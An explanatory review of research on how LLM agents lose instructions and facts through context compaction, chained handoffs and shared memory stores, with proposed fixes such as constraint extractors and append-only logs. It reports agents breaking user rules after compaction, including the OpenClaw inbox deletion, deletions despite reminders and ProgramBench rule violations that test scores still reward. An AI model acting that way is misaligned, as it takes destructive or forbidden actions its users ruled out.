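Developers can save money by having a cheaper model write the summary. Salle and colleagues tested this on PaperBench with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. When Haiku summarised for Opus 4.6, scores stayed within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. The difference may be because Haiku and Opus come from the same company, but the experiment cannot show that, so a developer would have to test each pairing.

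A model does not necessarily summarise its own history well either. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of the rules when it summarised its own research histories.

### Why scores hold up while rules disappear

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: agents must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules are in the user's first message, so compaction removes them unless the summary repeats them. OpenCode's summarising prompt has an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, and 1.93 by the tenth.

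Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The scores remained steady because they depend on the finished program, and the agent can recover most of what it needs to produce that from its own files. If a summary omits which functions the agent has written, the agent can read the code to find out, but it can't learn from the code that the user banned internet access. A benchmark that counts passed tests also gives full marks to a program that passes them all, even if the agent broke the rules to build it.

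Real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions between people and the coding agent Claude Code, and used a language model to extract 269 user instructions that were still in force when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how to work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as telling the agent to leave certain files alone. When a second model judged the summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and feature requirements were again lost less often than the other two kinds.

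Salle and colleagues tested whether saving the old context would solve the problem by writing the full history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. PaperBench scores did not improve for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The project facts in the file were mostly ones the agent could already find in its own work. The agent had no reason to search the file for rules, because nothing in the summary suggested that any were missing, and finding one would not have raised the score.

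It is harder to establish whether losing rules leads to more violations. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%), and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the Claude Code sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Violations were more common after a drop in both comparisons, but either difference could be due to chance. Compaction also cannot explain most of Opus 4.6's violations, because 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs on ProgramBench broke a rule before their first compaction.

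The inbox experiment gives stronger evidence of harm because it compares the same summaries with and without the rule restated. The forbidden action is also the next step in its task, so an agent that has listed emails for deletion and forgotten to wait will probably delete them. An internet ban is a weaker test because an agent that forgets it may never need the internet.

### How losses accumulate

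After the first compaction, each summary draws partly on an earlier one, as also happens when agents pass summaries to one another. A dropped rule therefore stays lost unless the user restates it.

The ProgramBench figures show why the first loss is a poor basis for predicting later ones. If 0.92 of three rules disappear at the first pass, each rule survives with probability $1 - 0.92/3 \approx 0.693$. If that probability applied independently at every pass, the expected number missing after ten would be

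$$3 \times (1 - 0.693^{10}) \approx 2.92.$$

The measured figure is 1.93, so about 14 times as many rules survive as the calculation predicts. The losses are not independent, because a rule that has survived several passes is more likely than average to be in a run where the model keeps rules well.

Mixing two kinds of model produces much the same pattern. Suppose half the runs use a model that keeps each rule in 97% of passes, and the other half use one that keeps it in 42%. On average, a run is missing 0.92 rules after one pass and 1.89 after ten. Nearly all the rules that survive the later passes are in runs that use the first model. The average is misleading for a developer using either model, since the first is fairly dependable and the second loses almost all the rules within a few passes.

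Losses can also speed up when a history is summarised repeatedly. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, such as avoiding the Redis database or allowing seven retries instead of the usual three, then alternated summarising with further work. The summaries kept 91% of the constraints after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. If each round had kept 91% of the remaining constraints, 75% would have survived all three. Total compression rose from 9-fold to 31-fold over the three rounds, so the later summaries had less room for each constraint. The model went on working confidently, using ordinary defaults in place of the lost constraints.

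### Other models and larger windows

The 17% retention in Wang and colleagues' main test and the 81% in real coding sessions measure different things. The 17% comes mostly from smaller models, and the inserted rules were often unrelated to the surrounding work. A ban on using someone's name, for example, is easy to overlook when summarising unrelated programming. Users' real instructions usually concern the current task, which makes them more relevant to a summary of it.

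Stronger models may lose less, but a high benchmark score does not guarantee it. The compaction threshold affected neither GPT-5.4 nor Opus 4.6, yet GPT-5.4 dropped more than three times as many ProgramBench rules as Opus 4.6. Neither model is among the newest at the end of 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

Salle and colleagues tested thresholds of only 16–38% of a million-token window, so their results may not hold for agents that compact later. An agent that waits until 90% would compact less often but summarise far more text each time. The results at shorter lengths suggest that each pass would then lose more, but none of these studies tested this.

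### Clearing old material instead of rewriting it

Many old tool results are easy to obtain again, so software can remove them before the rest of the history is summarised. In the method Salle and colleagues tested, the agent keeps the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results. A short placeholder replaces each older result, but the tool's name and inputs remain. PaperBench scores with this method were close to those with summarising alone. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Lindenbauer and others, in which placeholders worked as well as summaries on software tasks and cost less.

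Discarding the model's old reasoning is riskier. Removing it before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse without it.

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue for dropping summaries altogether. They object that nobody can predict what a summary will omit and that prose hides which finding led to which action. They add that summarising interrupts the agent, uses resources and can introduce false statements. Their system instead removes whole pieces of the history in a fixed order, without calling a model.

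The agent marks the start and end of each piece of work and labels it as exploration or action. For each action, the agent also names the explorations it relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, the software starts removing material from the oldest finished action, because the resulting edits are already in the project's files. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. Within each piece, it removes bulky search results first, then smaller tool results, and removes the whole piece only if that does not free enough space. It never removes the user's messages, so an instruction like Yue's would stay in the context word for word.

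Semenov and Dorofeev had an agent work through the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in one continuous session with a limit of 80,000 tokens. The agent processed over 80 million tokens and scored 68.25% on average, compared with 68.40% for agents that began each task afresh. This shows that a long history need not lower an agent's score. But the tasks are unrelated, so the agent did not need to remember earlier ones, and the result is little evidence of whether it can recall what it needs.

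They also tried linked tasks on three real software projects, once with removal and once with ordinary compaction. Removal cost 23% less. On the Linux kernel, the compacting agent had to re-examine code that its summary no longer described in enough detail. The agent using removal got stuck setting up an emulator and needed human help. There was only one run of each, so these results illustrate the difference more than they test it.

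Removal changes the earlier part of the text, so providers can reuse less of it from their cheap cache. At a limit of 50,000 tokens, accuracy stayed about the same, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to read the same code again. The method also depends on correct labels. An agent that fails to declare a dependency may lose findings it still needs. The system still uses some summaries, since the agent writes a short description at the end of each exploration to replace the details.

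### Keeping facts and rules outside the summary

Zahn and Chana also measured the loss of precise facts, which are hard to shorten. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. The model then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12.

The true loss was probably greater, because keeping 40% of the facts would mean fitting 800 of them into 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters each. In the same paper's comparison of four models, Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly after only fivefold compression, and no model scored above 15% at tenfold.

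Zahn and Chana propose storing such facts as *Knowledge Objects*. Each consists of a subject, a property, a value and details of its source. For the refund problem, the subject might be "payment library 3.2", the property "batches above 500" and the value "3 of 20 timed out". The software computes a database key from the subject and property. When a question arrives, a small model identifies its subject and property, the software looks up the matching value, and a larger model writes the answer.

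Storing the facts in a database gave 100% accuracy at every size tested, up to 10,000 facts, because compaction doesn't change the database. With 7,000 facts, answering a question cost about $0.002, compared with $0.57 when every fact was put in the context. Accuracy fell to 80% when questions used unusual wording, because the small model could then produce a key that matched nothing.

A database of this kind works for facts an agent knows it needs, but less well for constraints, which need to be in the context whether or not the agent asks for them.

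One option is to put instructions in a file that the software loads every time. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that OpenClaw has such a memory file and that its contents survive compaction, but Yue's instruction was only in the chat. After the incident, the agent said it would add the rule permanently.

Users will not always remember to do this, so Wang and colleagues automated it. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint helped but was not enough, raising retention in the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. Their *constraint extractor* instead uses a small separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives. The model checks whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, the model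 adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the software attaches after every summary.

The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the rules, depending on the kind of history. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, close to the model's rate when the rule came immediately before the question. Part of the improvement probably comes from the list's position at the end of the compacted context, where the model is less likely to miss it.

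The extractor reads only what the user writes. It would extract "Never call the production database directly" but miss a limit that agent A discovered during testing or found in a project document. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe also only adds rules, so a developer would need a way to remove any the user withdraws.

Agents can break even a prominent rule, as the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder show. The delete tool in that experiment required no approval. If an unapproved deletion would be serious, the developer can make the software refuse the call until the user agrees, which works regardless of what the summary contains.

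## Handing reports and unfinished work to another agent

Work can be handed off many times in a row, with each agent rewriting what the last one wrote. How much information is lost along the way depends on whether the work is finished. A finished report contains established facts, which only have to arrive intact. Unfinished work has no answer yet, so its writer cannot be sure which observations will matter.

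### Passing on a finished report

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well agents pass on a report when that is all they have to do. A program generated short briefings about software migrations, technical incidents and deliveries. Each briefing contained twelve invented facts, such as the owner of a ticket, a deadline or a forbidden step. Six agents rewrote the briefing in turn. Each saw only the latest message and was told to pass on everything in it. A grading model then answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program checked the answers against the original facts.

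Zeng compared five formats. Two were prose, one of them with an instruction to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. The third was JSON, a standard format of labelled fields, with six fixed labels. The fourth used lines giving a subject, a relation and an object, and the fifth was a plain list of names and values.

A capable model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format after six rewrites. At worst, it lost about one fact in every three briefings, mostly in the first rewrite. Zeng also tried having each agent decide which item was most urgent before writing. This made messages 24–53% longer but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

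A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61–82% of the facts, or seven to ten of the twelve. The format mattered with this model: prose with the exact-copying instruction kept 96% of the facts after one rewrite and 82% after six, while JSON kept 80% after one and about 75% after six. The model lost facts when sorting prose into fixed fields, but facts that reached a field tended to stay there. About 99% of its JSON messages were valid JSON, so software that checked only the syntax would not have detected the loss.

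Zeng then tested whether a chain corrects mistakes. In chains that used the small model, a program replaced one owner's name with a wrong name after the third agent. The wrong name survived the next three rewrites in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the replacement, the correct name survived in 86–100%. Nothing else in the briefing revealed the right owner, so the later agents could not spot the error. The replacement had no measurable effect on the other eleven facts. If an agent in the billing group once writes "above 50" instead of "above 500", later agents that copy it carefully will preserve the wrong number.

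### Why other chains collapse

Chains in other studies lost far more. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with seven to nine billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a passing car. By the end of the chain, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. In the hardest setting, two models shared the work and the text passed through four languages in each round. By the tenth round, the original text supported only about 5% of the claims in the English version.

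Ao and colleagues reported that accuracy collapsed over fewer steps in the first version of their paper on planning. They used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. A single agent using the model gpt-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly. They then split the work among several agents. The first analysed the question but was told not to answer it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, and the last one chose an option. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

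According to Zeng, chains collapse when the agents have to transform the content or when the model is weak. A weak model is enough by itself, since Qwen2.5 lost facts when it only had to copy them. But chains of stronger models can collapse too. In Ao and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 89.9% alone but 37.0% in a chain of three.

Transforming the content does not always cause a collapse either. When Mohamed and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from one model's choice of words and had it translate repeatedly between English and French, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Instructions that forbade adding, omitting or changing details also slowed the damage.

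The first writer's omissions may matter more than the rewriting. Most of the drop in Ao and colleagues' experiment came at the first handoff. The later agents never saw the question or its four options, and the first agent's instructions didn't require it to repeat them. When the agents instead passed on a probability for each option, chains of three scored 75.2% on a subset of 50 questions, compared with 58.1% for prose. However, the first agent now had to work out an answer, so the format was not the only change. Zeng's explanation therefore fits the results, but it rests on comparing studies with different models, texts and measures. Zeng did not run the capable model on the tasks where other chains collapsed.

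Ao and colleagues also derived how losses add up along a chain. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $M_0$ the original material and $M_k$ the message after $k$ handoffs. For ideal readers, scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer, the total loss after $L$ handoffs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{k-1} \mid M_k).$$

Each term is the information about the answer that is in one message but missing from the next. A term can't be negative, but it is zero when the message is copied exactly, so a long chain of faithful copies can lose less information than one careless handoff.

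### Handing on a problem nobody has solved

Copying accurately is not enough when the writer has not found the answer. It is hard to measure what such a handoff loses on real tasks, because nobody can tell whether the writer failed to understand something or understood it and left it out. Liu (2026) avoids this problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* by building 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the experimenter knows and the agent has to discover.

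In one of these worlds, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The state of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicates how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. The screen doesn't show these rules, and it describes objects with made-up words so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows.

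An agent plays a world in *lives*. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule whose penalty is ending the life. The score for a life is the number of marks, from 0 to 5, that the agent earned on the way to the goal. Each new life has the same rules but a different layout and starting position, so a successor needs to know the rules and cannot just repeat a winning sequence of moves.

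For every world, Liu's design includes a note of at most 300 characters that states all the rules. One of the weaker models reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without this note and in 95.8% with it. So when an agent's own 300-character note fails to help, the agent still had enough room to write down the rules.

Liu compared six conditions. Two used single lives to find the lowest and highest scores to expect, and the other four used sequences of eight lives. The table gives the average scores for gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, counting only lives 5 to 8 in the sequences. The last column covers the ten worlds where this model lost most in handoffs.

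| Condition | What the agent starts each life with | What the writer of the note reads | All 56 worlds | Ten worst worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note | 1.96 | – |
| Relay | A 300-character note from the last agent | The previous note and one life | 3.77 | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the last agent | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 4.16 | 3.47 |
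| Record relay | The full record of earlier lives | No note | – | 4.29 |
| Memory | Everything, because the same agent plays all eight lives | No note | 4.41 | 4.24 |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note | 4.96 | – |

All six models in the study scored lower in the relay than as a single agent that remembered its earlier lives. The loss ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 marks across all the worlds Liu tested, or 19–48% of what a model gained from that memory. The eighth agent in a relay did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life for four of the models, and in its third life or between its second and third for the other two.

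### Where the loss comes from

Neighbouring sequences in the table differ in one respect, so the differences between them show what each change costs. On the ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 4.24 with memory and 1.65 in the relay, a loss of 2.59 marks. It splits into

$$2.59 = \underbrace{(4.24 - 4.29)}_{\text{new agent: } -0.05} + \underbrace{(4.29 - 3.47)}_{\text{one summary: } 0.82} + \underbrace{(3.47 - 1.65)}_{\text{summarising summaries: } 1.82}.$$

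A new agent with the full record did not score measurably lower than the agent that had lived through it. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks. The remaining 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss, were lost because each note was written from the previous note and a single life instead of from the record.

The ten-world figures probably exaggerate the loss. Liu chose these worlds because the gap between memory and relay was largest there, so in some of them chance will have hurt the relay or helped the single agent. Over all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%. Reading the record clearly helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.64 marks.

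The split also varies between models. On each model's ten worst worlds, summarising summaries accounted for 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra, the stronger model, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra. The weaker model lost about as much when it shortened a full record once, so giving it the full record solved less of the problem.

The loss was largest for worlds that a model could only just work out. When gpt-6.1-sol could reach the goal within two lives using its memory, the relay lowered its score by only 0.03 marks. The drop was 0.62 when it needed three or four lives, and 1.01 when it needed more or never succeeded. In an easy world, one agent finds the rules and its successors only have to pass them on, much as in Zeng's experiment. Harder worlds require evidence from several lives, and no agent in the relay sees more than one. A stronger model therefore doesn't remove the problem, because people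 will give it harder tasks.

### Why better instructions did not help

Liu tried to improve the notes by changing the request to the writer. On the ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with the plain request and 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one. It scored 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. In a separate test with notes of up to 1,500 characters, Liu asked the writer to mark which rules it had verified and to record anything it could not explain. The score with this request was 3.49, compared with 3.83 for a plain request with the same limit.

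An agent can follow such instructions and still leave out the decisive detail. Suppose the refund timeouts happen only when a batch mixes two currencies. On Tuesday agent A sees three failures and writes down the batch size, the library version and the server. If A is asked to list what it cannot explain, it will list the timeouts, but it has no reason to mention currencies, which are one of dozens of properties of each batch. On Wednesday another agent sees two more failures and writes a similar note. Anyone who compared the two days' logs could look for what the five failed batches had in common, but the two notes don't contain enough detail for that comparison.

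To see what the notes contained, Liu had a model check each one against the list of true rules. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of rules that the relay's notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, and then stayed there. A rule that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time. A rule that was missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. If these rates always held, and every new rule were correct, gains and losses would balance when the share $p$ of correct rules satisfied $0.14(1-p) = 0.11p$, or

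$$p = \frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.11} = 0.56.$$

This is close to the 50% that Liu measured. The notes stop improving because each new life adds few of the missing rules, while each rewrite loses a few of the known ones.

Writers found missing rules more easily when they had access to the record. On twelve worlds that included the ten worst, notes written from the record stated 47% of the rules correctly, compared with 24% for relay notes. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next 16% of the time with the record, compared with 8% for relay notes. Both kinds of note had the same length limit, so the improvement came from what the writer could see.

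Longer notes helped too. On the ten worst worlds, raising the limit in the ordinary relay from 300 to 600 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 2.48, and 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83. Going to 3,000 brought no further gain. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for observations as well as conclusions, so it can partly replace the record. When the writer already had the record, 1,500 characters were no better than 300.

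This makes Liu's main result less alarming for systems that can use longer notes. Notes of up to 1,500 characters, about a long paragraph, recovered 84% of the loss on the ten worst worlds without any access to the record. But these worlds have only five to eight rules each. A real project has many more facts to pass on, and no one knows how long its notes would have to be to recover as much of the loss.

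### What theory predicts

In *iterated learning*, each learner in a chain learns from the one before. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes the field's best-known result, which Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007. If learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and each sees only data that the previous one produced, the chain converges over time to the learners' *prior*, meaning what they believed before seeing any data. The original evidence eventually has no influence. In an experiment with people, the chains settled on rising straight-line relationships within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

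That result applies most directly to chains like the translation experiments, where no new evidence arrives after the start. Liu's agents each add a life of fresh experience, and their scores were still rising on average in the eighth life. For them, a better comparison is the ideal that *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) attributes to Aaron Beppu and Griffiths, called *posterior passing*. Each learner hands on its complete beliefs, and the next one uses them as its starting point. If $r$ is a possible rule and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two agents' independent observations, the second agent should believe

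$$P(r \mid d_1, d_2) \propto P(d_2 \mid r)\, P(r \mid d_1).$$

The second agent needs only the last factor from the first. A chain of agents that passes it on learns as much as one agent who saw all the evidence.

A chain of agents that passes on only its best guess can fail to learn at all. Suppose the agents at the billing shop think there is a 20% chance that the payment library causes the timeouts and an 80% chance that the test server does. Each day's evidence is twice as likely if the library is at fault, so it doubles the odds that the library is the cause. If each agent hands on its full probabilities, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, 4:4 and 8:4, and after three days the library is the more likely cause, at 67%. But suppose each agent writes only "probably the server", and its successor weighs one new day of evidence against the original 20%. Then every agent reaches 33% and writes the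 same note, however long the chain continues.

Writing down "33% library" would solve the problem in this example, but an agent can only give a probability to an explanation it has thought of. If nobody has considered currencies yet, there is no belief about them to pass on, and only the observations can help a later agent. For the same reason, a ledger of confirmed and open ideas couldn't replace the record in Liu's worlds.

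### People and programmers

Liu modelled the relay on an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues had chains of people play unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives, then left a written message for the next player. Players described how the game worked, what to aim for, what to avoid and which strategies succeeded. The chains improved at about the same rate as individuals who played alone with unlimited lives.

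This doesn't prove that people hand over knowledge better than models do. The layout of Liu's worlds changed between lives, so successors could not reuse a route. Many of the worlds' rules also take more than one life to discover. The human players had two lives each and could test an idea before writing about it. People can play a version of Liu's worlds, but the study includes no human results.

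*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) studied handoffs between programming agents. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters began 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit in response to a failed test, which gave 181 stopping points. A second agent then took over with the original task, the partly edited files, and either nothing else or one of three accounts of the earlier work: the full record of events, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields.

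The extra text mainly saved effort. When the second agent was also Qwen, the median run took 99 events (actions or tool results) with the files alone, 41 with the full record, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured note. The share of tasks solved rose from 46.4% with the files alone to 52.5% with the full record, 51.4% with the summary and 50.8% with the structured note, though the last two gains could be due to chance. The share rose more for Devstral, which solved only 34.3% of tasks with the files alone, 49.2% with the full record and about 44% with either note.

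These averages include 61 stopping points where the first agent had already solved the problem and the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. At another 110, work remained and the first agent had broken nothing that worked before. The three models solved 14–24% of these from the files alone and 24–28% with whichever account worked best for each model. Gemma, the third model, did slightly worse with either kind of note than with no note.

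A full record or summary of the first agent's work helped most when the second agent took over after a failed test. The files contain the first agent's edits, but not which tests it ran, what failed or why it changed the code in response. In these handovers, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks from the files alone and 38.7% with either the full record or the summary, although there were only 31 such cases.

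The coding results are compatible with Liu's but cannot confirm the main finding. KC and Budathoki studied a single handoff, so no agent summarised a summary. Their agents also knew what they had to build and inherited the edited files. The modest difference between the full record and the notes resembles the loss from one summary in Liu's split. A chain of coding agents, each working from the previous one's note, could lose more, particularly when looking for the cause of an intermittent fault.

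### Putting the record in front of the writer

Liu's result seems to conflict with Salle and colleagues' finding that saving an agent's full history to a file did not improve its scores. But those agents had to decide to open the file, whereas the software in Liu's compaction relay showed the writer the record every time it wrote a note. Salle and colleagues' agents also had their own project files to consult, while an agent in Liu's relay receives only the note.

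Agents should write each new summary from the record, not from the last summary. This takes less computation than keeping the record in the working agent's context, because the summary's writer needs to read the record only once per handoff.

The evidence for the rule is good within Liu's worlds, but the rule has not been tested far beyond them. Each world is small, and the record of eight lives is short enough for a model to read in full. A project that runs for weeks may produce a record too long for any model to reread at each handoff, so the writer would have to work from selected parts. Liu tested the effect of reading the record on only three models, all from OpenAI, and does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to real software work. Summarising from summaries can also work well, as it did for Anchan and Sen's ledger agents, probably because a running balance already contains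 what the next step needs.

### What to decide at a handoff

A finished report often doesn't need rewriting, because software can forward the original text unchanged, which removes the risk of a copying error. If an agent does have to restate it, the best format depends on the weakest model in the chain. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, prose with the exact-copying instruction kept every fact and used 143 tokens per message, while JSON kept 99.8% of facts and used 194. JSON also made the model do about four times as much hidden reasoning, which providers charge for. With the small Qwen model, JSON lost facts more slowly than prose. Zeng tested only six handoffs, but the figures suggest that JSON would overtake prose after nine or ten.

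A note handing over unfinished work needs to be longer, because it has to include observations as well as conclusions. Fixed fields can help, mainly because software can fill some of them without relying on the agent's judgement. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, a program copied the names of the changed files, the latest test command and its result from the logs. The model wrote the rest, including its understanding of the problem, what remained uncertain and what to do next.

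No format was best in every case. KC and Budathoki describe one task that the second agent solved only with the structured note, which identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about a partial fix. On another task, the full record and the free-form summary both led to a solution, but the agent failed with the structured note because it didn't make clear whether the earlier tests had passed. On a third, only the full record led to a solution. A sensible note therefore combines fixed fields with space for anything that doesn't fit them, and gives the location of the full record.

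For the refund timeouts, a handoff might contain the following:

| What to hand over | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The original request and its constraints, word for word | "Find out why refund jobs time out. Never call the production database directly." | Software copies it |
| The latest test and its result | 20 runs on the test server with library 3.2, 3 timeouts | Software copies it from the log |
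| Raw details of the failures | The complete input files of the three failed batches | Software attaches them |
| Explanations considered, with the evidence for each | Server fault: likely but untested. Network fault: ruled out, because local runs also timed out | The agent writes it after reading the record |
| Where to find the record | The location of the logs since Monday | Software adds it |

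The original request belongs at the top. The later agents in Ao and colleagues' study had to work without the question, while KC and Budathoki gave every successor the full task description. The attached input files matter because nobody knows yet which property of a batch causes the timeouts. With those files, a later agent could discover the mixed currencies even if agent A didn't mention them.

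The next agent also needs to know how far to trust the note. KC and Budathoki told every second agent to treat the earlier agent's account as historical evidence and to check important claims against the current files. Some agents still accepted a mistaken interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach. If the note labels "server fault" as untested, the next agent has a specific claim to check before relying on it.

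## Writing and merging entries in a shared store

An entry in a shared store may have dozens of readers over several weeks, whereas a handoff note usually has one, who opens it straight away. Readers of a shared entry are also likely to believe it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents that could consult only a shared store repeated a false claim as fact in 97–99% of tests when the store held that one claim and nothing to contradict it. The developer therefore has to decide who may write, whether agents can change existing entries, and what happens to an entry before others see it.

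### Who may write

The simplest rule is to let every agent read and write everything. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, which uses this rule for two or four agents working on the same task with no main agent in charge. The rule suits a small team in which every agent needs all the information. A company's agents may need more separation, because an agent that answers customers shouldn't read notes meant for the finance department.

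MemClaw, a commercial memory service, divides a customer's agents into groups called fleets. Each entry records which agent wrote it, which fleet it belongs to, who may see it, whether it is still current and which earlier entry it came from. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports tests of the live service. The same people built the service and the tests, so the good results need independent confirmation. But they also published the faults they found and the logs behind their figures.

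To check whether sources could be traced, the testers wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry naming the one it came from. They could follow every chain back to its start, with the right writer at each step. They had to stay below the service's limit of ten writes a second because earlier, faster runs had lost parts of chains.

Restricting access worked less well. An agent with a low trust level could fetch another fleet's entry if it had the entry's identifier, because the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The company fixed this within a day, and the service then refused all 36 such requests in a new test. In addition, 72 of 164 searches returned an entry that the agent should not have seen, although a separate test of 80 searches from other fleets found no leaks.

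A store also needs a rule about what writers can state about themselves. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent submits an entry with six fields, and the software rejects any other fields. The software then adds the source, the time and a score for the source's authority, so an agent can't make a guess look official by labelling it official.

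### Adding entries instead of editing them

In DeLM, agents can only add to the shared log, so no agent can erase what another observed. A FACT entry records a finding, and a FAIL entry records an approach or hypothesis that the evidence contradicted. Both have fields for the evidence and the conditions under which the entry applies. Agents also post a short summary when they finish a piece of work, and a separate task list shows who is working on what.

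An agent that finds a defect in someone else's result adds a FAIL entry describing when the defect occurs. The failure stays open until an agent deals with it, and agents must resolve any failure that affects their own solution before submitting. In the billing group, an agent that successfully sent batches of 800 with library 3.3 would leave the entry for the 500 limit in place and add a FAIL entry recording that the limit did not hold under version 3.3. Agent B would see both entries.

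Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, comparing it with a single agent that used the same model and underlying software.

| Model and set-up | Accuracy | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, one agent | 71.7% | 27 min | $9.01 |
| GPT-6-Astra, two DeLM agents | 85.0% | 17 min | $13.65 |
| GPT-6-Astra, four DeLM agents | 81.7% | 13 min | $23.90 |
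| Claude Opus 5.5, one agent | 81.7% | 131 min | $20.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents | 93.3% | 65 min | $17.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four DeLM agents | 89.2% | 53 min | $29.98 |

The gains in accuracy are uncertain because there were only ten tasks, each run three times. The accuracy of the two GPT-6-Astra agents had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs.

The log was essential to the speed-up. When Mao and colleagues replaced it with direct messages between two agents, the pair was only 3–9% faster than a single agent. Accuracy with GPT-6-Astra fell by just three points, so most of the gain in accuracy must have come from something else. In one run, the log kept two agents from duplicating work as they designed an optical device. One agent read that the other had just begun tuning the same five measurements, so it stopped its own search and worked on the material instead.

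Four agents were faster than two but less accurate. Mao and colleagues attribute this to each agent building less of its own solution and taking more from the others, which means a defect in one shared result can spoil several submissions. DeLM has no central check on entries. Each agent tests its finished solution against the original task, which works for programs because a bad component often fails a test. But a needlessly low refund limit would pass every test, because small batches still work.

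### Checking an entry before admitting it

Many systems therefore check an entry before other agents can read it. Li and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which entries to admit, from admitting everything to asking a language model to judge each claim. Six agents wrote to a store over six rounds, and another agent then answered questions using only the store. The researchers wrote all the source material, so they knew which claims were false and which sources were copies of others.

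Agreement between agents was little evidence that a claim was true, because agents repeat what they read. When the researchers stopped agents running Claude Opus 5 from reading the store, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Most of the extra claims were therefore prompted by the store and added no new errors or evidence.

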